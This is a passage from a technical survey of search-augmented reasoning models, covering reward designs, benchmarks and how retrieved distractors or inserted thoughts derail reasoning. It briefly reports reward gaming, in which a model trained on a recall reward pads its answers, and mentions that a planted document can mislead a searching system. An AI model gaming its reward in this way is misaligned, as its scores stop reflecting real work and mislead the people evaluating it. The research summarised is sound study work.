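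| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy | Prompt tokens | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 136 | 2,106 |
| Fixed worked examples | 46.7 | 301 | 1,406 |
| Summary | 61.7 | 607 | 2,117 |
| Short trace | 46.7 | 605 | 1,455 |
| Long trace | 43.3 | 961 | 1,531 |

The summary and the short trace were the same length, so prompt length does not explain the 15-point difference between them. With either kind of trace, the model wrote about 30% less, perhaps because it imitated a finished solution instead of working out its own. With the summary, the model solved two more problems than it did with no memory.

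Long traces did better than short ones when weaker models solved easier problems. Zhang and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a compression method that makes the models skip parts of their reasoning. Long traces beat short ones in 16 of 18 settings and helped most when the model skipped the most. That comparison did not include summaries. With another compression method, long traces lowered accuracy in eight of ten settings.

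Adding memories to the prompt takes less time than their length suggests, because a model reads prompt tokens in parallel but writes one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that writing one token took as long as reading 15 to 87. On GSM8K, a model with memories and short reasoning took 3.2 seconds per question, including 0.7 seconds for retrieval. Full reasoning without memories took 3.7 seconds and was 2.1 points more accurate.

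They report that their method is faster than full reasoning on every dataset, even counting retrieval, but their figures for the harder MATH problems do not support this. The model took 4.49 seconds there and retrieval took 0.68, for a total of 5.17 seconds, against 5.12 for full reasoning. A keyword search takes about a millisecond and would make the method faster again, but it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in their comparison of retrievers.

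## Training a model to search while it reasons

The systems described so far mostly leave the reasoning model unchanged. They either tell it in a prompt how to search or let a separate component, such as REALM-Retrieve's small trained policy, decide when to search. Prompting fails if the model has never learned to write useful queries or to use what comes back. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran Search-o1's prompted loop with ordinary Qwen2.5 models on seven sets of factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged an exact match of 20.6 with the loop and 30.4 with standard RAG. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did better with the loop, scoring 31.0 compared with 28.1 for standard RAG.

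A larger model may not search even when told to. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues told the reasoning model Qwen3-32B to use a search tool on questions that take about six documents to answer, and it averaged 0.92 searches per question.

A developer could train the model on example traces with well-placed searches, but good examples are hard to collect in large numbers. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers, so nobody has to mark where a search was needed. The model writes a trace, a program runs any searches the model issues, and the final answer receives a score. The training algorithm then makes the tokens the model wrote more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad.

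### How Search-R1 works

Jin and colleagues released Search-R1 in March 2025. They used a one-paragraph prompt template to tell the model to reason inside thinking tags whenever it gets new information, to write a query between search tags if it lacks some knowledge, and to put the final answer between answer tags. The template contains no advice on how to solve a problem or when a search is worthwhile, because they wanted the model to learn those habits in training.

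For each query, the program inserts three unrefined passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia between another pair of tags. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program adds a note that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again. Each trace is limited to four actions.

The reward is the exact match of the final answer, so it is 1 or 0. There is no reward for good queries or correct formatting. Jin and colleagues tried two standard algorithms for turning the reward into updates:

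- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the reward, makes tokens more likely when the trace did better than predicted, and limits how far each update can go.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no second network and compares each trace with others the model wrote for the same question, five in this case.

In one published example, models were asked for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained the same way but without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the fragrance, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location, which it already had. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as checking, but it added nothing to the answer.

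### Masking the retrieved text

A finished trace contains text from two writers. The model wrote the thoughts and the queries, and the search engine supplied the passages. Retrieved-token masking restricts the update to the model's own tokens. In simplified form, the loss that training minimises is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t}.$$

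Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the trace, $x$ is the question, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the trace did than expected. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from a search. The full PPO and GRPO objectives also limit the size of each update and penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and the mask applies to that penalty too.

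Suppose the question is how many carbon atoms cinnamaldehyde has, and the trace is ten tokens long, counting each word as one token. The probabilities are illustrative.

| $t$ | Token | Writer | $m_t$ | Probability | $-\log$ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find | model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | marker that opens a query | model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 | cinnamaldehyde | model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
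| 4 | marker that closes a query | model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5 | formula | search engine | 0 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 6 | is | search engine | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 7 | C9H8O | search engine | 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 8 | so | model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 9 | nine | model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | marker that ends the answer | model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The answer is right, so let $A_t = 1$ for every token. With the mask, the loss is $4.85 / 7 = 0.69$. Without it, the loss is $12.45 / 10 = 1.25$, and the three retrieved tokens contribute 61% of the total. The unmasked update would mostly teach the model to predict database entries, which the search engine provides anyway. It does more damage when the answer is wrong. If the model had written "ten", $A_t$ would be negative, and the update would make "C9H8O" less likely after "formula is", although the passage was correct.

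Retrieved text makes up a larger share of real traces than of this one. Search-R1 allows up to 500 tokens of retrieved text, while the thoughts between searches in the published examples are only a sentence or two.

With the 7-billion-parameter base model and PPO, the mask raised average exact match from 34.3 to 43.1 and improved scores on all seven question sets. Standard RAG scored 30.4, so masking accounted for more than two thirds of Search-R1's lead over it. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the mask raised the average from 26.2 to 30.3 but slightly lowered scores on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The Bamboogle difference was two answers out of 125.

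### Results on seven question sets

Jin and colleagues trained on two sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ), and tested on those and five others. NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly ask for a single fact, and the other four are multi-hop. The table gives exact match for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Method | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
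| No search | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Prompted search (Search-o1) | 15.1 | 44.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Standard RAG | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 scored highest on every set, including the five it had not trained on. The third row is the fairest comparison because both models trained on exact match and so learned the wording that metric accepts. Search still added 15.5 points. The published 41% improvement is over standard RAG, whose model had no such training.

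The result also depends on the starting model and the algorithm. With the instruction-tuned version of the same model, PPO reached 38.5 and GRPO 39.6. With the base model, GRPO reached only 35.0. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster but that its reward could collapse late in training.

### Training on the model's own notes

The mask also stops the model from learning directly from the content of the documents. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the mask on the documents but has the model write down the relevant evidence, in the original wording as far as possible, before it answers. Since the model writes these notes, $m_t$ is 1 for them, and training can improve how it selects and combines facts.

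The notes also have their own reward, called the evidence reward. A frozen model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B, reads the question and the notes and writes an answer, and the reward is the F1 of that answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues use a different family so that the notes have to make sense to a model that doesn't share the main model's habits. The total reward is the sum of the evidence reward, the F1 of the main model's answer, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting. As with the note rewards in AutoRefine and EviNote-RAG, no part of the reward compares the notes with the documents.

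Removing the notes and their rewards lowered the average F1 over seven datasets from 58.6 to 57.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.4 to 49.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had the largest drops, 7.5 points on Bamboogle and 6.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The ablation removes the writing of notes, the training on them and the reward together. No run keeps the notes but masks them, so the effect of training on the notes rather than masking them is unknown. R-Search beat a version of Search-R1 trained on the same data by 1.3 points with the larger model and 0.3 with the smaller, averaging exact match and F1 over all seven datasets.

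### What a score for the answer does not teach

GRPO gives every token in a Search-R1 trace the same credit, so the redundant search for McComb's location received as much credit as the two searches that found the answer.

A correct answer can also follow a search that found nothing. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked the 2018 Wikipedia copy that most of these projects use and found that it lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents for three multi-hop question sets. No search could find the evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. It answered 831 of them correctly on every attempt and learned nothing from those, because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts. On the other 866, GRPO reinforced whatever queries came before the lucky guesses.

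Adding the missing documents raised exact match by 2 to 6 points, which was more than the difference between training methods. When Zhao, Ding and colleagues instead dropped the unanswerable questions, training on the old and new copies gave nearly the same results, so the unanswerable questions were the cause.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) discourages lucky guesses more directly. It gives no reward for an answer the model writes before recording any evidence, even if the answer is correct. The drawback is that a model trained this way has to search for facts it already knows.

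A model can also search well and then answer wrongly. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171-1174 monarch belong to?" One search found two of the three facts needed, that the monarch was Naratheinkha and that a king called Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was the father. If the model then answers wrongly, it gets the same zero reward as a model that found nothing, and if all five attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO.

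### Rewarding the searches themselves

Huang and colleagues generated 14,000 training questions from Wikipedia and recorded which passages support each intermediate fact. During training, a search earns credit for every required fact it finds for the first time. They compared adding this credit to the score of the whole trace with giving it only to the tokens of the query that found the fact. With Qwen3-4B, average F1 over seven question sets was 51.25 with a reward for the answer only, 52.64 with credit added to the whole trace, and 54.34 with credit given only to the query. When they shuffled the credits between attempts at the same question, F1 fell to 52.22, so most of the benefit came from rewarding the right query.

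They also tested a stricter rule that withholds credit for a fact until the model has found the facts it depends on. In the Burmese example, the model would earn nothing for finding the Pagan dynasty until it had found the father. The score with this rule was 52.96, which suggests that useful evidence should count even when the model finds it out of order.

The trained model found more evidence but was not clearly better at using it. On 1,200 test questions, it retrieved all the required passages for 167, up from 142, and none of them for 551, down from 616. When the two models found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good.

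Other rewards need no labelled passages. An information-gain reward measures how much a search raises the model's own probability of the correct answer. In IGPO, one such method, the reward for step $t$ is

$$g_t = \log P(a^* \mid h_t) - \log P(a^* \mid h_{t-1}),$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer and $h_t$ is the history after the search. If a search raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. A second search that returns the same facts earns about zero. *IG-Search* (2026) instead compares the retrieved documents with random ones. In *OASES* (2026), whose step reward also tracks how answerable the question has become, the reward can be negative. Two misleading searches lowered the score from 0.444 to 0.286 and then to 0, and the model went on to give a wrong answer.

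Zhao, Ding and colleagues compared four methods using the same questions, corpus and code. GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations. It gives a step more credit the closer it is to the end of the trace, which favours short traces. Tree-GRPO restarts from points partway through a trace and compares the branches. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B. For the last column, the untrained model also wrote a query from the same search history, and both its query and the trained model's went to the search engine.

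| Method | Exact match | Searches per question | Share of supporting documents found per query, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (answer only) | 49.5 | 1.72 | 41.7% → 37.2% |
| IGPO (information gain) | 49.1 | 2.99 | 43.6% → 43.1% |
| GiGPO (favours fewer steps) | 47.2 | 1.62 | 40.0% → 49.6% |
| Tree-GRPO (compares branches) | 44.6 | 2.07 | 42.6% → 39.8% |

Only GiGPO learned to write better queries, but it stopped searching too early to benefit. IGPO searched almost twice as often as GiGPO, and much of what it retrieved repeated earlier results. Zhao, Ding and colleagues explain that when the answer is wrong, the information gain is the only reward, so the model learns to keep searching. Starting from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Base, IGPO scored 29.7 and Search-R1 scored 45.5, probably because the probability a weak model assigns to the correct answer is mostly noise.

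Rewarding only the answer worked best in three of the five settings tested. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose reward is based on labelled passages rather than the model's own estimates. Nobody has tested these two kinds of reward side by side.

### Learning to correct an answer

*WebSeer* (He, Yang et al., 2026) trains a model to find and correct its own wrong answers. In the first stage, a model answers a question, then checks the answer with the same tools. If the check correctly finds a mistake, the model tries again with the whole history in view. The successful traces become training examples, with the same mask on tool results. In the second stage, reinforcement learning lets the model submit up to 20 answers to a question and see the F1 score after each one. The reward for an answer with score $r$ on the $T$-th attempt is $r\,\alpha^T$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1.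 When $\alpha$ is below 1, a late correction earns less than an early one.

In testing, the model can answer each question only once. On 512 HotpotQA questions, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 68.8% correctly after the first stage, 67.3% after ordinary GRPO with one answer per trace, and 70.9% after training with repeated answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the corresponding scores were 76.2%, 76.0% and 78.9%. These gains of about three points are small for tests of this size, but they appear on both. Tool calls on HotpotQA fell from 13.4 to 7.9 per question.

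Without the first stage, the model's output became so malformed that no tool call worked, and accuracy was zero. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were unstable even with that stage.

### Outside the training questions

The five extra sets in Search-R1's evaluation are still short questions about Wikipedia facts. More varied practice is one way to prepare a model for a wider range of questions. *MASKSEARCH* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) blanks out one to four names, dates, terms or numbers in a Wikipedia paragraph and trains the model to fill them in by searching. These blanks are separate from the loss mask, which the method also uses. The model then trains on HotpotQA. Across six sets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0 with this preparation and 67.7 with Search-R1's method alone. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 65.3 and 57.2.

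These scores measure recall, which a long answer can raise by including many words. Wu, Guan and colleagues found that a model rewarded for recall games the reward. They instead trained with a reward from a larger model that judges each answer, but still used recall for the final evaluation. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer answers.

WebSeer scored much higher than Search-R1 on three harder datasets. On FanoutQA, whose questions need about seven facts, it scored 55.4% and Search-R1 scored 12.6%. But Search-R1 could search only a local copy of Wikipedia, while WebSeer could search the live web. Untrained Qwen2.5-14B with web search scored 45.5%, so most of the gap came from the tools.

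BrowseComp-Plus removes this problem by giving every system the same documents. It uses 830 questions from BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues collected the pages that support each answer, had 14 students check them over more than 400 hours, and mixed in distractors. The collection has 100,195 documents. They tested each model with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural retriever that compares meanings:

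| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, neural retriever | Searches per question, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 |

Search-R1 did no better than a model of the same size without its training. Some of GPT-5's lead comes from memory, since it answered 26.2% of the questions without search, possibly because BrowseComp was in its training data. But finding the documents was the main difficulty, since GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% when it searched with BM25 and 93.5% when Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents.

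Smaller models trained with newer methods had the same trouble. In *MetaRAG* (2026), two 7-billion-parameter agents trained on ordinary factual questions scored 2.65% and 3.49% with BM25 as the retriever.

The training questions are a likely cause. A model can answer almost all of them within eight searches, so raising the search limit gives it little practice with longer searches. When Zhao, Ding and colleagues raised the limit from 4 to 32 searches in both training and testing, three of their four methods scored about 5% lower.

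An open model of similar size can do far better. Wizwand's *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus*, a list of results from January 2026, includes a 30-billion-parameter research agent, TDR-30B-A3B, that scored 44.5% using the same neural retriever as Search-R1, which scored 10.4%. TDR-30B-A3B made 30 searches per question. With a different retriever, FABLE, it scored 66.6%. The highest score on the list is 78.4%, for GPT-5 with Mixedbread's search. Scores from different lists can vary by a point or two, because Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* accepts answers judged by either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-32B.

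Most reported scores for newer models are on the original BrowseComp, where models search the live web. GPT-5 scored 54.9%, and *SearchArt* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9%. In July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 91.2%, according to the benchmark site Steel.dev. These scores can't be compared with those on the fixed collection, because search engines differ and the web can contain leaked test answers.

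## How retrieved text can derail the reasoning

A search that finds the right document does not guarantee a right answer, because it usually returns distractors as well, and these can lead the model astray. Derailment means that a model abandons or corrupts a sound line of reasoning after outside text enters it. A wrong answer is not enough to establish this, because the model might have failed without the text as well. A developer can check for four signs:

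- Over repeated attempts at the same question, the model is right less often with documents than without them.
- The model drops an approach that was working. To check this, a developer can copy the trace just before the insertion, let the model finish one copy with the text and one without it, and compare the two. Searches that interrupt a model while it is still exploring strategies are one cause.
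- The model adopts a premise that appears only in a distractor.
- The model quotes the right fact or concept and then does not apply it.

The carbon question nearly showed the third sign, since the model could have accepted the wrong total of ten in the inserted note. People can also derail the reasoning deliberately, because a single planted document can mislead a system that searches while it reasons.

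*Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) gives a clear example of the fourth sign. Models used a music-analysis tool's output to decide whether a piece had moved to a major or a minor key. When the tool stated the conclusion, every model was nearly perfect. When it gave measurements one elementary step away from the conclusion, accuracy fell by up to 43 points. This sign is weaker evidence of derailment than the others, because a model may lack the skill to apply a fact regardless of its source.

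### The same question with and without documents

Detecting the first sign requires a score without documents, which many tests of retrieval leave out. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its benchmark, DeR2. For this benchmark, 81 doctoral students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025. For each question, they listed the concepts needed to answer it, then collected documents that explain those concepts and distractors on the same topic that don't explain them. Each question comes with 6.5 documents on average.

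Fourteen models answered every question under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them and the average for all 14:

| Model | Question alone | With the needed concepts | With relevant documents | With relevant documents and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
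| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of 14 models | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

Relevant documents alone helped all 14 models. With distractors added, 12 did worse than with no documents, although four of those lost less than three points. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025 and were among the newest models tested, so the weakness may be shrinking. But Gemini 3 Pro, released only a month earlier, lost 10.5 points.

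Models scored 12.5 points lower on average when they had to extract the concepts from relevant documents than when they received them as a list. Adding distractors lowered scores by another 11.7 points.

Ying and colleagues attribute the last loss to the documents leading a model to give up a workable solution from memory, after which it fails to build a new one from the evidence. The scores fit this explanation, but the reasoning traces do not settle it. For five of the models, a grading model compared the concepts in each trace with the required list. The traces used 28% of the required concepts whether the model saw only the question, the question with relevant documents, or the question with both relevant documents and distractors. The share rose to 69% when the prompt included the concepts. Since the five models answered about half of the questions correctly while apparently using just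 over a quarter of the required concepts, either the grader missed many concepts or the questions have other solutions. In either case, the measure is too crude to show how the distractors caused the loss.

The benchmark has other limits. All the documents were in the prompt from the start, so it tests standard RAG more directly than inserting documents into a reasoning trace. A ByteDance model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, graded the answers. The students were supposed to keep a question only if a test model failed it three times without the concepts, yet the 14 models averaged 55.9% without them. Stronger models explain at most part of this, since even DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 52.2%.

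The most serious limitation is that the researchers cut the middle out of any input longer than 30,000 characters (about 7,500 tokens) to fit every model's context. They do not state whether this cap applied to each document or to the whole set. If it applied to the set, adding distractors would have pushed relevant text into the part that was cut, and some of the loss would come from missing evidence rather than derailment. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.3 points when distractors were added to the relevant documents, which suggests that enough evidence remained after the cut.

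### Distractors across eleven tasks

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks with a benchmark called NoisyBench. It contains 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets, each posed four times: alone, after random documents, after an unrelated chat history, and after a hard distractor. For the multi-hop questions, the hard distractors are misleading passages already in the original datasets. For most other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long text that resembles the question but does not help answer it. A second check removed any distractor that changed the correct answer or gave it away.

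The effect depended heavily on the combination of model and task. Each cell below shows the score without a distractor, then the score with a hard one:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (multi-hop facts) | 87.3 → 37.4 | 80.0 → 67.2 | 85.0 → 64.3 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| MultihopRAG (multi-hop facts) | 84.0 → 33.0 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 65.0 → 28.0 |
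| BBEH-Mini (logic) | 70.2 → 35.2 | 55.3 → 39.6 | 53.0 → 33.6 | 34.3 → 21.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 87.7 → 83.2 | 76.0 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 90.0 | 56.0 → 45.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 84.4 → 69.8 | 81.6 → 76.3 | 78.2 → 73.2 | 71.0 → 60.3 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 → 60.5 | 93.0 → 33.7 | 93.0 → 74.4 | 94.0 → 62.4 |
| Retail customer service with tools | 74.8 → 25.2 | 63.9 → 26.3 | 67.8 → 25.4 | 53.9 → 24.3 |

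Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on each multi-hop set but only 4.5 on AIME, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 34.6 on AIME and much less on the multi-hop sets. How a model handles distractors on one task therefore doesn't predict how it will handle them on another.

Unrelated text also lowered scores. Random documents reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA from 84.4 to 72.0, nearly as much as the hard distractor did. On MultihopRAG, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower with random documents (41.0) than with the hard distractor (63.3).

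The reported drop of up to 80% comes from the smallest DeepSeek model tested, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score pulls down sharply, and this model's score on retail customer service fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean fell by 38% and the ordinary average by 29%. A user who asks only once could see a larger loss, because most of the scores give the chance that at least one of several attempts is right.

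The paper also reports that random text alone can make models misbehave, and cites lower scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence. But the scores of 60.5 and 33.7 come from the hard distractors. With random documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 90.0 and DeepSeek-R1 87.0. Better evidence comes from a test of whether models express a drive for self-preservation, where an unrelated chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

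Models wrote more, and were right less often, when the distractor was more similar to the question. Lee and colleagues infer that the model spends tokens checking whether the similar text matters. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, but models did not write more when the distractor was longer, so length does not seem to be the main cause. Lee and colleagues also measured attention in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added. The model gave much more attention to the added numbers when it was wrong than when it was right.

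Longer reasoning did not make up for the distractors. The researchers generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and retail customer service and less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they tried. Because they compared answers to the same question, the result can't be explained by hard questions getting longer answers. It does not show that cutting the reasoning short would help, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more.

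Tools had a similar effect. When the same models could call a retriever and a calculator over several steps, they did better than without tools on clean questions but worse on questions with distractors. One likely reason is that a wrong idea from a distractor enters the next query, which then retrieves more text of the same kind.

### A reward for finding the helpful passage

Lee and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness. Prompts that told the model how to use a long context changed little, and fine-tuning on worked examples usually lowered scores. Reinforcement learning did better. They used GRPO, as in many search-trained models, with a reward for a correct final answer. A second version added the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model marks the part of its reasoning where it copies or paraphrases the useful information, and a judge model gives a reward of 1 if that part matches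 a reference text known to be helpful and 0 if not.

RARE, unlike the rewards for notes in AutoRefine and EviNote-RAG, gives no credit for evidence to a model that ignores the context and answers from memory. But it needs a reference text for every training question. For tasks without one, the researchers had a model write hints and removed any that gave away the answer.

With hard distractors, the average scores were:

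| Model | Untrained | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Adding RARE raised each model's score by about two points over training with the answer reward alone. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the answer reward. The largest gain the paper attributes to RARE, from 35.7 to 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, appears to come from an arithmetic error. The harmonic mean of the 11 published scores is 44.6, which is still 6.5 points above training with the answer reward alone.

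The baselines are also unstable. Untrained Qwen3-30B scores 41.6 with hard distractors in the training results but 35.0 in the main results, a difference three times as large as the gain from RARE. All three models improve with RARE, so the gain is probably real, but it is small.

### Unhelpful text inside the model's own trace

DeR2 and NoisyBench put the extra text in the prompt. In Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, the text went into the reasoning itself. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought:

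- rambling with no information about the problem, such as "let me break this down step by step" with no steps
- reasoning about a completely different question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- reasoning about the right question that contains mistakes and ends in a wrong answer

First they asked distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, whether each thought was helpful. Most recognised rambling and irrelevant thoughts with high accuracy, and larger models did better. The models were poor at spotting mistaken reasoning.

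Then the researchers placed the same thoughts at the start of the model's trace and let it continue. Every kind of thought lowered accuracy on a mix of mathematics, science and coding problems, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts, which the models had easily recognised, were among the most damaging.

In 28 of the 30 failures examined, the 70-billion-parameter model carried on with the topic of a short irrelevant thought, which was the first tenth of a full one. It paused to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but it only rechecked its work on the wrong question. Counting phrases like "wait" in a trace is therefore a poor test of whether a model has noticed a problem.

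With these short irrelevant thoughts, larger models did worse than smaller ones. The smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and the same pattern appeared in two other model families. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, size made little difference. In other experiments, larger models did better. Lee and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were less affected by distractors in the prompt, though the gains levelled off at 14 billion parameters. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models faulty steps in mathematical reasoning. Arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and large models' accuracy by much less. Unnecessary steps reduced even the smallest models' accuracy by at most 6%. Larger models may therefore be at a disadvantage only when the inserted text starts a different task, which a stronger model may continue more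 fluently.

Adding an instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the thought was mistaken or was a full-length thought about an altered question, but accuracy in these cases was still at most about half of what the model scored without any insertion.

A later study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), found much better recovery. The study had nine open models solve problems, changed each trace at a point between 10% and 90% of the way through, and had the model continue from there eight times. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step from another model. Others replaced a step with a random Wikipedia paragraph or added a false mathematical fact. Most models usually still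 reached the right answer. On logic problems, QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

Recovery cost tokens. After a Wikipedia paragraph, QwQ's trace was 167% longer than the original, not counting the inserted text.

Two differences explain much of the gap between the studies. Yang and colleagues inserted text before the model had written anything. In the later study, the model always had some of its own reasoning to return to, and earlier changes did more harm. The later study also used only problems that all nine models could solve, so a model could recover from a false step by working the problem out again. In retrieval, the model searches because it does not know the answer, so it may be unable to recover this way.

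A developer also cannot count on the model to notice the insertion. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four open reasoning models whether someone had edited their traces. The models did no better than chance without a warning in the prompt that this might have happened, and only slightly better with one. When told that a trace contained an irrelevant extra step, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. But when the extra step was on topic and did not follow from the rest, their accuracy at detecting an edit fell well below chance. Distractors from a search engine are usually of this second kind.

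Training can help models recover from misleading text. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has models continue from the beginnings of failed attempts and rewards them for reaching the right answer. The trained models lost less accuracy after misleading beginnings but gained slightly less from correct ones. A search system would face the same trade-off, since a model that relies less on inserted text will also make less use of good results.

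### Does it matter whose voice the text is in?

These results seem to conflict with Passage Injection, where Tang and colleagues found that models handled poor passages better inside the trace than in the prompt. Different comparisons explain part of the conflict. Tang and colleagues compared two places for the same passages, while Yang and colleagues compared an inserted thought with no insertion. Text in the trace could do less harm than text in the prompt and still be worse than no inserted text.

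It is unclear why a model would correct a passage that puts Northern Ireland in the United States, yet follow an irrelevant thought to the end. One explanation is that models tend to check text marked as coming from a source, but not text in their own first-person voice. Tang and colleagues explained their own result in nearly the opposite way, suggesting that a model checks a passage more critically once it is part of the model's reasoning.

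*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. Models facing moral dilemmas committed to a planted view far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement, and the word "your" caused the effect. However, the effect was much weaker in newer models, and the models had no fact to check in a moral dilemma.

The study by von Recum and colleagues offers a more direct test. They added the word "Wait" after each change to see how much a prompt to reconsider helped. The table shows the gain on logic problems, as the percentage-point change in the share of problems where most of the eight attempts were right:

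| Inserted text | Inserted 10% of the way through | Inserted 90% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of an unrelated chain of thought | 20.5 | 6.7 |
| Random Wikipedia paragraph | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| False mathematical fact in the first person | 1.1 | 0.4 |

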